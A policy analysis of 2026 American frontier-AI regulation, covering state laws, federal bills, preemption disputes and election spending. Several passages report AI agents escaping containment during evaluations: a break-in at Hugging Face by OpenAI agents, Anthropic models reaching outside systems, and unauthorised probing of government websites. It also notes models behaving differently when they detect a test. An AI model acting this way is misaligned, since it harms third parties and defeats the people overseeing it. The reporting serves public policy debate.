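WTOP News gives the Illinois damage threshold as $1 million. The correct figure is probably $1 billion, because the act closely follows California's and $1 million of damage is too little to count as a catastrophe.

The Illinois audits begin in 2028. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. They assess a company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* adds that companies must give employees anonymous ways to report concerns, and that the ban on materially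 false statements about catastrophic risk starts a year before the audits.

An audit of this kind mainly establishes whether a company follows its plan. A company could follow a weak plan faithfully and still release a dangerous model. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Without agreed standards for frontier models, two competent auditors could disagree. California began to address this problem in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

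State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so these laws can affect its practices nationwide. But the laws rely mainly on disclosure. Officials can fine a company for hiding a risk or breaking its published commitments, though none of the three laws requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model.

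Disclosure rules also have gaps. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer might not have to report an agent that broke into another company's systems but injured nobody, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act lists loss of control without requiring an injury.

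On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond SB 53, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Two years earlier Newsom had vetoed a bill that contained both shutdown and outside checks. The legislature would still have to turn most of the recommendations into law.

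### The break-in at Hugging Face and the industry's warnings

Loss of control had been a forecast until July 2026, when a break-in by OpenAI's agents made it news. OpenAI said the break-in happened during "an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI had therefore prompted the agents to hack but failed to contain them.

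The AI Kill Switch Act followed within days. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

Yet the bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. The bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. The break-in began in such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion makes sense when a test stays within its limits, since developers should not fear penalties for finding faults. Congress could keep it for those tests but not for tests in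 which an agent reaches someone else's system.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement that month called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI, track how far AI systems can research and develop new models. This monitoring would help the government decide when to slow development but would not slow it directly.

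Lau and colleagues report that in September Anthropic disclosed the fourth case in which one of its models had reached outside systems during a security evaluation, and OpenAI said its models had accessed or probed American and Australian government websites without authorisation. According to the New York Times, OpenAI employees had warned that the company supervised its testing poorly, but executives brushed the warnings aside to keep releases on schedule. If that is accurate, better technical controls would solve only part of the problem, because managers under commercial pressure might not use them.

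In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the promise the same day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but made no similar commitments. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model at the time.

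Encode, Design It For Us and 18 other organisations wrote to the Senate on 16 September, between the first promises and the pause. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published, they said advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The signers ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as an individual. The signers asked for evaluations before release and also before companies use models internally, which would have mattered in the Hugging Face case.

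### The accord of 29 September

The accord that Trump and the six technology leaders signed on 29 September addressed some of the same issues but was not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors, dedicated oversight teams and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, which oversees the effort, later gave developers until 31 December to hire auditors.

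Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in October that he thought such promises would not hold. He cited "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Every company might prefer that all of them test carefully. But a company that delays a model for two months while its competitors carry on may lose customers and researchers to them. A law that imposes the delay on every company reduces that risk.

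Voluntary restraint also carries a legal risk. In September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating their slowdown. Companies can defend themselves against such a claim more easily if they are following a statutory limit than if they agreed on one among themselves.

The pledges still had some value because the companies made real sacrifices, even though they could end each delay at will. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch, and Amodei said in late November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

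### Three federal bills in December 2026

By early December, Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would displace stronger state laws. They differ on who tests a model, when they test it and what a company must prove.

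**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. As introduced in July, it put more duties on bigger developers. Anyone using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents. Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. The top tier was for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, estimated that this tier included roughly five companies and called the July version "a visibility bill at heart".

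Each company in the top tier would hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to assess its safety measures continuously. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A very profitable or useful model could pass this test while carrying a considerable risk to people who had no say. The developer would also choose and pay its verifier. The bill's sponsors recognised that this could compromise the verifier's independence from the industry, and would have had the Government Accountability Office, Congress' auditor, report on it every year.

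The July bill contained one strong preventive power. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary could issue a provisional order to restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. This procedure suits an emergency, but a model may have a dangerous ability for months before anyone can show that harm is imminent.

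Trahan revised the bill in November without Obernolte's formal support. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, the September letter's main request.

**The MONITOR Act**, introduced by Schiff, would set up a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would assess the models, as under the FRONTIER Act. The important difference is that FRONTIER lets a company release a model unless the government finds a reason to stop it.

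**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and later a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. This rule seems to closely fit the damage at Hugging Face.

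The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They see the timetable as the draft's biggest problem. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

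To meet a demand to prevent catastrophe, someone must have the power to stop a dangerous model before it does harm. SAFE and MONITOR would both meet that demand, although a licence required only for release would come too late for a model that escapes during testing. FRONTIER would meet it in an emergency but otherwise rely mostly on disclosure and audits. The laws of California, New York and Illinois would meet only a demand to disclose risk, though the Illinois law adds a check on whether the disclosures are true.

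MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes another proposal, Senator Cantwell's October plan, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write risk-based standards and auditors would confirm that developers met them before release. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress that month was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are under existing law.

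On 30 November Amodei published an outline that appears considerably stronger than the leaked draft. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed risk assessments before training, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Casar replied that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

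Casar and Senator Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary defines it partly as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Models already outperform most people at many intellectual tasks, so a court would need to know which tasks count and whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert. An agency could write tests to answer those questions, but it would face much the same measurement problems as a licensing office.

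### Objections to approval before release

Proposals for government testing before release predate the 2026 bills. In 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy run such tests and that developers hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary vetting of this kind. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Requiring approval therefore appears to have some precedent in American practice.

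A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe. Testers can look for dangers they have thought of, but a model may behave differently once it detects a test, and users may find abilities that the testers missed. Official approval could then give the public false confidence. Developers' own tests have the same weakness, yet developers rely on them to decide on releases. Additional testers with no stake in the launch date should catch some faults that the developers' testers missed or played down.

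Rules can also go out of date. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, prefers FRONTIER because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law and draws on specialist verifiers' expertise. Private verifiers can probably hire faster and pay better than a federal office. But an agency can revise its standards without a new act of Congress, so the risk of outdated rules is a stronger objection to fixing tests in a statute than to the binding, government-set standards in SAFE.

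Licensing would give an administration leverage over the companies it licenses. Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 after questioning how the military used its AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). An official who wanted to punish a company could delay its application and call the delay a safety review. FRONTIER's July text guards against this by requiring the secretary to issue written findings and justify an order at a hearing. A licensing law could provide some of the same protection by setting a deadline for each decision and giving developers a quick appeal.

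The underlying disagreement is about who should bear the burden when a model's tests are inconclusive. A licensing system keeps the model off the market, so the company loses money, while a system of emergency orders allows its release, so the public carries the risk. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely will reasonably prefer emergency orders, but if the probability is anywhere near Amodei's estimate of 1 in 4, licensing is clearly the better choice.

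American approval would not bind a developer in China, and one of Amodei's reasons for not stopping is the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. This objection is stronger against an open-ended pause than against a review lasting a few weeks. It is also a reason for the kind of international work that Pacing the Frontier called for. Cantwell suggested one modest step, a secure line to China for use when an AI incident threatens either country.

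### Lawsuits over dangerous development

While Congress debated, states asked courts to act. In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, Lau and colleagues report. The eight attorneys general who sued in October over ChatGPT's effects on young people made a similar request about self-improving models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

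Negligence law generally holds a company responsible only for harm it should have expected. OpenAI can argue that no agent had done anything like this before July, but no developer can make that argument about the next break-in. This gives the whole industry a financial reason to improve containment even if Congress passes nothing.

A court order like the one Florida is seeking could restrain OpenAI sooner than any of the federal bills. But it would leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue, and with no federal standard to apply, a judge would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail.

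## State AI laws and federal attempts to override them, 2025 to 2026

Most American rules on chatbots and frontier models in force in 2026 came from the states, and the states' suits against OpenAI also relied mainly on state law. From May 2025, the House, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to override state AI laws, in some cases without waiting for Congress to legislate. By early December 2026 they had not overturned any state AI law, although Colorado rewrote its main AI law and a Utah bill died while federal officials were opposing those measures.

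### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption comes from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. In express preemption, a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating a subject. In implied preemption, a court infers the same result from a statute that has no such provision. The court may find that Congress regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. It may also find a conflict, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law would obstruct Congress's goals.

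For example, if a federal law required a developer to keep a test result secret and a state law required it to publish the result, the federal law would override the state law. A state law that only required an extra report would usually survive, since the developer could file the report and still obey federal law. Businesses often use "conflict" more loosely, to mean any difference between state laws.

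An express preemption clause can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than the federal rule does, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states exceed it. A moratorium can be harsher than a ceiling, because it can bar states from acting even though it sets no federal rule.

Federal statutes that preempt state law often contain savings clauses, which list the kinds of state law that Congress means to leave alone, but these clauses don't fully guarantee that such laws will survive. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a state-law suit over a missing airbag because the suit conflicted with federal policy on car safety, even though the federal statute had a savings clause.

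An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. It has the force of law only where the president uses a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even though he was trying to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice.

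### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Republicans used a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, so they did not need Democratic votes. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin exaggerates the opposition to overriding state AI laws, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise failed.

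Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, pursued the same aim through federal agencies. It required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any federal broadband programme money left over after they had paid to build their networks. The Commerce Department had to list the onerous laws.

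The task force could sue, but it had no federal AI statute to cite. The order suggested arguing that state laws regulate interstate commerce unconstitutionally or conflict with existing federal regulations. The commerce argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. The funding condition may have put more pressure on states, since a state could lose money before any court ruled on its law. A state could argue in response that only Congress may attach such a condition.

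Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws or ban state AI regulation. He was right about the law, but federal pressure can influence state legislators before a court rules.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 aimed to prevent discrimination by software that helps decide matters such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced it with a law that relies mainly on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits probably added to the pressure for change, but they do not fully explain it, because Polis had voiced doubts about the original when he signed it and the state had postponed its start before Trump issued his order.

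In Utah, the White House opposed HB 286, a bill that would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents to the state within 15 days, and publish child protection plans for widely used chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration wrote to the state senate's majority leader on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Many issues affect a primary, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him.

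### The March framework and the FTC's proposed statement

On 20 March 2026, the administration asked Congress to pass a law setting a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI in place of "fifty discordant ones" (White House, 2026). Under the proposed framework, states could not regulate AI development or unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it.

The framework would let states keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and laws of general applicability, which apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else. It is unclear whether states could keep chatbot laws for minors. One passage protects "generally applicable laws protecting children", which would cover a ban on child sexual abuse material but perhaps not a law written only for companion chatbots. Another seems broader, because it would let states keep enforcing "particular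 laws to protect children".

The administration also opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules, preferring existing regulators and industry-led standards. If Congress had followed both recommendations, states would have lost their power over frontier development and no new federal body would have taken it up. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act combined preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. Lennett presents this combination as an attempt to overcome resistance to preemption in Congress, including among Republicans.

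Trump's December order asked the FTC for a statement on preemption. On 1 July the agency voted 2–0 to invite comments on a proposed policy statement. In it, the agency claimed implied preemption, meaning that federal regulation already overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that law by the time of the vote.

Courts already strike down state laws to the extent that they conflict with federal law, so the dispute is about which part of federal law a state AI rule would conflict with. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and states have long enforced their own consumer-protection laws alongside it. An agency can use a policy statement to tell companies how it reads the law, but the statement does not bind judges. In its comments to the FTC, EPIC said the agency had no authority to preempt state law.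 A company could still cite the statement in court, and a cautious legislature might avoid passing a bill that the FTC had called invalid.

### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

The June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, and it divided Congress and the lobby groups. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, opposed its preemption clause. Ted Lieu and his co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their concern was reasonable, because even a state that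 wins such a case may spend years defending its law.

When the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they replaced this clause with section 9(b). In the text that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) published, states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification that concern catastrophic risk;
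- reports of safety incidents to a government body.

Four savings clauses would still let states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the people and companies that use or deploy AI, protect minors from harms from AI, and set rules for state agencies' purchase and use of AI. The first clause would preserve much of the law behind the suits against OpenAI, including consumer-protection and negligence law.

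Section 9 covers much narrower subject matter than the June draft, but its override would last longer because it has no end date, whereas the June draft set a three-year period. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year limit on state laws at a panel on 1 December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies with more force to a permanent clause.

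The word "new" could also be read in two ways. It might mean obligations that states create after the act passes, which would leave California's SB 53 in force, or obligations beyond those in the federal act, in which case the act would override much of SB 53. The sponsors' July summary supports the second reading. In it, the office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets of the clause. Courts do not always give a sponsor's summary much weight, so Congress would do better to clarify the meaning in the act itself.

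Section 9 also covers more companies than the rest of the bill. The federal duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but section 9 defines a developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a company trained a dangerous model with half that computing power, the bill would place no safety duties on it, and a state could not require it to disclose catastrophic risks or undergo an audit for them. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for focusing on a "handful of companies" and sparing start-ups, in a statement published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. That is a reason to exempt small developers from federal regulation, but Congress could exempt them without forbidding states to regulate them.

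States could also lose their powers before the federal system worked. Section 9 has no delayed start, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules on safety plans and on licensing private verifiers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute otherwise welcomed the bill, but in comments carried by Capitol Releases it asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

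A provision outside section 9 would also override state law, by making the private verifiers immune from state and federal lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The savings clauses would not preserve other lawsuits against verifiers, because they limit only section 9. Immunity may persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

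States could help enforce the federal rules but could not add to them in the three areas. A state attorney general could opt in to receive reports from developers and sue those that broke the rules. If the U.S. attorney general sued first, the state could not sue over the same violations while the federal case was pending.

Rules on whistleblowers probably fall outside the three areas, so a state could still protect employees who report dangers. The federal bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The June draft had included whistleblower protections.

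### Trahan's turn to a floor

On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised bill that changes section 9(b) to floor preemption, under which state laws would stand if they were more protective than the federal act. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By 4 December all three main federal bills on frontier AI would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

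While Trahan was still negotiating with Republicans, more than 3,800 Massachusetts voters signed the petition against preemption that Encode and Design It For Us supported. Kaitlynn Cherry of Design It For Us described preemption as "AI amnesty". The petition put some pressure on Trahan, but its signers were a small share of the state's roughly seven million people. The midterm elections probably mattered more, since they gave Democrats control of the next House. In her 1 December essay, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argued that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

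The change also lost her Obernolte as a partner, at least for the moment. He had not signed on to the new version, although the two were still talking. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, had argued in June that overriding state AI laws would take bipartisan compromise. A federal floor would also take bipartisan compromise while Trump is president, because Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities required to override a veto.

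A federal floor comes closer than the July bill to the October demand that states be free to make their own AI laws. Its main weakness is that it can be hard to tell whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. A minimum wage is a single number, so anyone can see whether a state's is higher, but safety laws differ in several ways at once. If federal law gave every frontier developer 72 hours to report an incident, and a state gave only the largest developers 24 hours, the state law would be stricter on timing but cover fewer companies. A judge who compared the two laws as wholes might strike down the state law. A better test is whether the state's duty adds protection to the federal one, which it plainly does here.

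Some cases would be hard to decide even under that test. For example, a state might require developers to publish detailed results from weapons-related tests. Outside researchers could then check the developers' claims, but attackers might learn which safeguards fail. People could reasonably disagree about whether such a law protects the public better than a federal rule that allows redactions.

By default, courts would apply the test, either when a state sued a company that refused to comply or when a company sued to block the state's law. Congress has made other arrangements for privacy law. Under the main federal law on financial privacy, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determines whether a state law gives people greater protection. For health privacy, federal rules define when a state law is "more stringent", which gives courts criteria to apply.

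An agency could give one answer for the whole country, probably sooner than the courts. The natural choice would be the Commerce Department, which would be the regulator under the bill. But Trump had already ordered it to list "onerous" state laws, so states would have good reason to distrust its rulings. A statutory definition applied by courts would be slower but harder for a hostile administration to manipulate.

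### Three state rules under each approach

Three example laws illustrate the practical differences. The first requires chatbots to have parental controls and crisis procedures for minors, as California's does. The second is a ban on nudify tools like Minnesota's, with civil penalties for the companies that offer them. The third requires an annual outside audit of frontier developers, as Illinois's does.

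| State rule | Full moratorium, 2025 House text | Section 9(b), July 2026 text | Floor preemption, November 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safeguards for minors | Unenforceable for ten years | Survives | Survives |
| Ban on nudify tools | Civil penalties unenforceable for ten years | Survives | Survives |
| Annual outside audit of frontier developers | Unenforceable for ten years | Overridden | Survives if more protective than the federal audit |

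The moratorium would have stopped the chatbot rule and the audit because both regulate AI specifically. The House text exempted criminal penalties and general laws that treat AI like other technology. A state could still have used a criminal law on intimate images to prosecute a classmate who posted a fake nude, but it could not have fined the company that sold the tool.

The chatbot rule would survive section 9(b) because it does not concern catastrophic risk. Even if it did, a savings clause would protect it as a law for minors. That clause would matter if the state also required reports of cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, because the bill's wording on safety incidents is broad. A similar reporting rule for adult users would be more likely to be preempted. The ban on nudify tools would survive because it does not concern catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident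 reports. A court could still strike it down on free-speech grounds, which no savings clause can prevent.

Section 9(b) was written to replace the Illinois audit. Once the federal rules were in place, large frontier developers would undergo an annual federal audit instead.

Under a federal floor, a court or agency would have to compare the two audits. Both are annual, so the result might depend on who may serve as an auditor, what the auditor examines and how much the company must publish. If another state required an audit only every three years, an annual federal requirement would probably override it. If a state's audit were exactly as strict as the federal one, it might not count as "more protective", but that would matter little if one audit could satisfy both laws.

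### The industry's case and the evidence of conflict

At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave two examples to support the common complaint about a patchwork of state laws. He said some states require companies to verify users' ages but restrict them from collecting or keeping the personal information needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently, so a company may not know which laws cover it.

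The difficulty in his first example is real, but it would rarely make compliance impossible. A company can often comply with a limit on retention by checking a document and then deleting it. If one state banned collecting what another required, the company could obey both laws by treating users in the two states differently, although this would cost money and require knowing where each user lived.

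The argument is potentially strongest for rules on how developers build models, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country and could not satisfy two states that demanded incompatible training methods. The existing frontier laws make no such demands. The California, New York and Illinois laws share a revenue threshold and a duty to publish safety plans, and differ mainly on audits and on deadlines for incident reports. A developer that meets the shortest deadlines and undergoes the annual Illinois audit would satisfy the other states on those points. For frontier laws, the texts therefore largely support Demand Progress's claim that states had harmonised their rules.

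Section 9(b) would therefore override state laws that already resemble one another, and mostly leave alone the chatbot and privacy laws that Schruers complained about. It could still prevent state laws from diverging later. Newsom's November proposals for testing and emergency shutdowns go well beyond the laws of New York and Illinois, and another state could adopt a different testing standard. Developers would then face duplicate, and perhaps contradictory, tests.

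Schruers also said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. This is plausible for a small company with a companion chatbot, which might have to follow different disclosure and age rules in a dozen states. But it is a poor argument against the frontier laws, because their revenue threshold exempts small companies from most duties.

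In November 2025 the CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding the states' AI laws would leave the federal budget about $600 billion better off over the years to 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. The effect of state laws on adoption is the main point in dispute, so the estimate is weak evidence for preemption.

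The industry's argument that national risks need national rules is stronger. A biological attack would not stop at a state border. The federal government has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that a state office lacks, and only it can negotiate with China. Fiefia agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. It is harder to decide what should happen before Congress acts.

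### The states' case

States have moved faster than Congress, which has passed no law on frontier models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect a president to sign one within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. If they are right, overriding state laws before a federal system is ready would leave developers with fewer duties for at least a year, while models are improving quickly.

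Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", and audits are a good example of what they could test. Illinois will require an audit every year and California requires none, so other states can see what the Illinois audits find and how much they cost before deciding whether to require them. Colorado's experience also supports the argument, because its first law, whether or not it was a mistake, applied only in Colorado and was replaced in two years. A poor federal law would bind the whole country, and Congress seldom revises technology laws quickly.

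The comparison of states to laboratories fits frontier models less well than chatbots. Developers tend to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, so California's rules affect people in Texas, who cannot vote for California's legislature. The results are also harder to compare, because developers use the same practices in states without a frontier law. That is a legitimate reason to want Congress to set the main rules, but it does not justify removing state rules before Congress has adopted its own.

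Butler offered a middle course at the panel, saying Congress should match the strongest state protections in federal law and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts in the ordinary way. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have less reason to add to it, which would give companies much of the consistency they want. A federal floor would therefore give the industry an incentive to support a strict standard, since a weak one would encourage states to keep legislating. Under a ceiling, the industry benefits from a lenient standard.

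### The governors' proposal to divide the work

On 22 November the National Governors Association called on Congress to create a national AI framework that preserves states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes the recommendations as a bipartisan agreement. The federal government would oversee national and international risks, while states could still govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee.

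This division resembles Fiefia's and fits the three example rules fairly well. States already protect children and punish sexual abuse, so they would keep the chatbot rule and probably the ban on nudify tools. Auditing frontier developers for catastrophic risk would seem to be a federal responsibility.

People who agree on the division could still disagree about preemption. If the federal government oversees catastrophic risk, Congress could make its rules a ceiling, as in section 9(b), or a floor, as in Trahan's revision. Four days before the governors' announcement, Newsom had proposed state testing and shutdown powers for the same risks that the division would give to Washington. A floor would let California go ahead if its rules were stronger than the federal ones, while a ceiling would require it to rely on Congress.

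## The November 2026 election and whom youth groups speak for

The youth-led group issued its demands late in a campaign in which other AI advocates were threatening candidates and spending heavily on their races. In its letter of 7 October, Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, Gold reported. Semafor's summary of the youth-led group's demands contains no comparable threat.

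### Campaign money

Most of the AI money came from two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, opposes such an override. Public First's network was therefore working for the youth-led group's position on state laws, and Leading the Future was working against it.

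Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A tracker run by the writer Molly White counted $79 million from all AI super PACs, but it covered only House and Senate races. Some of the rest went to state races, including over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida.

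The most expensive fight was the June primary for a House seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, sponsor of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry's network did not gain an ally by defeating Bores. The race also lost the network a planned second donation of $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who dropped it after the company's employees protested.

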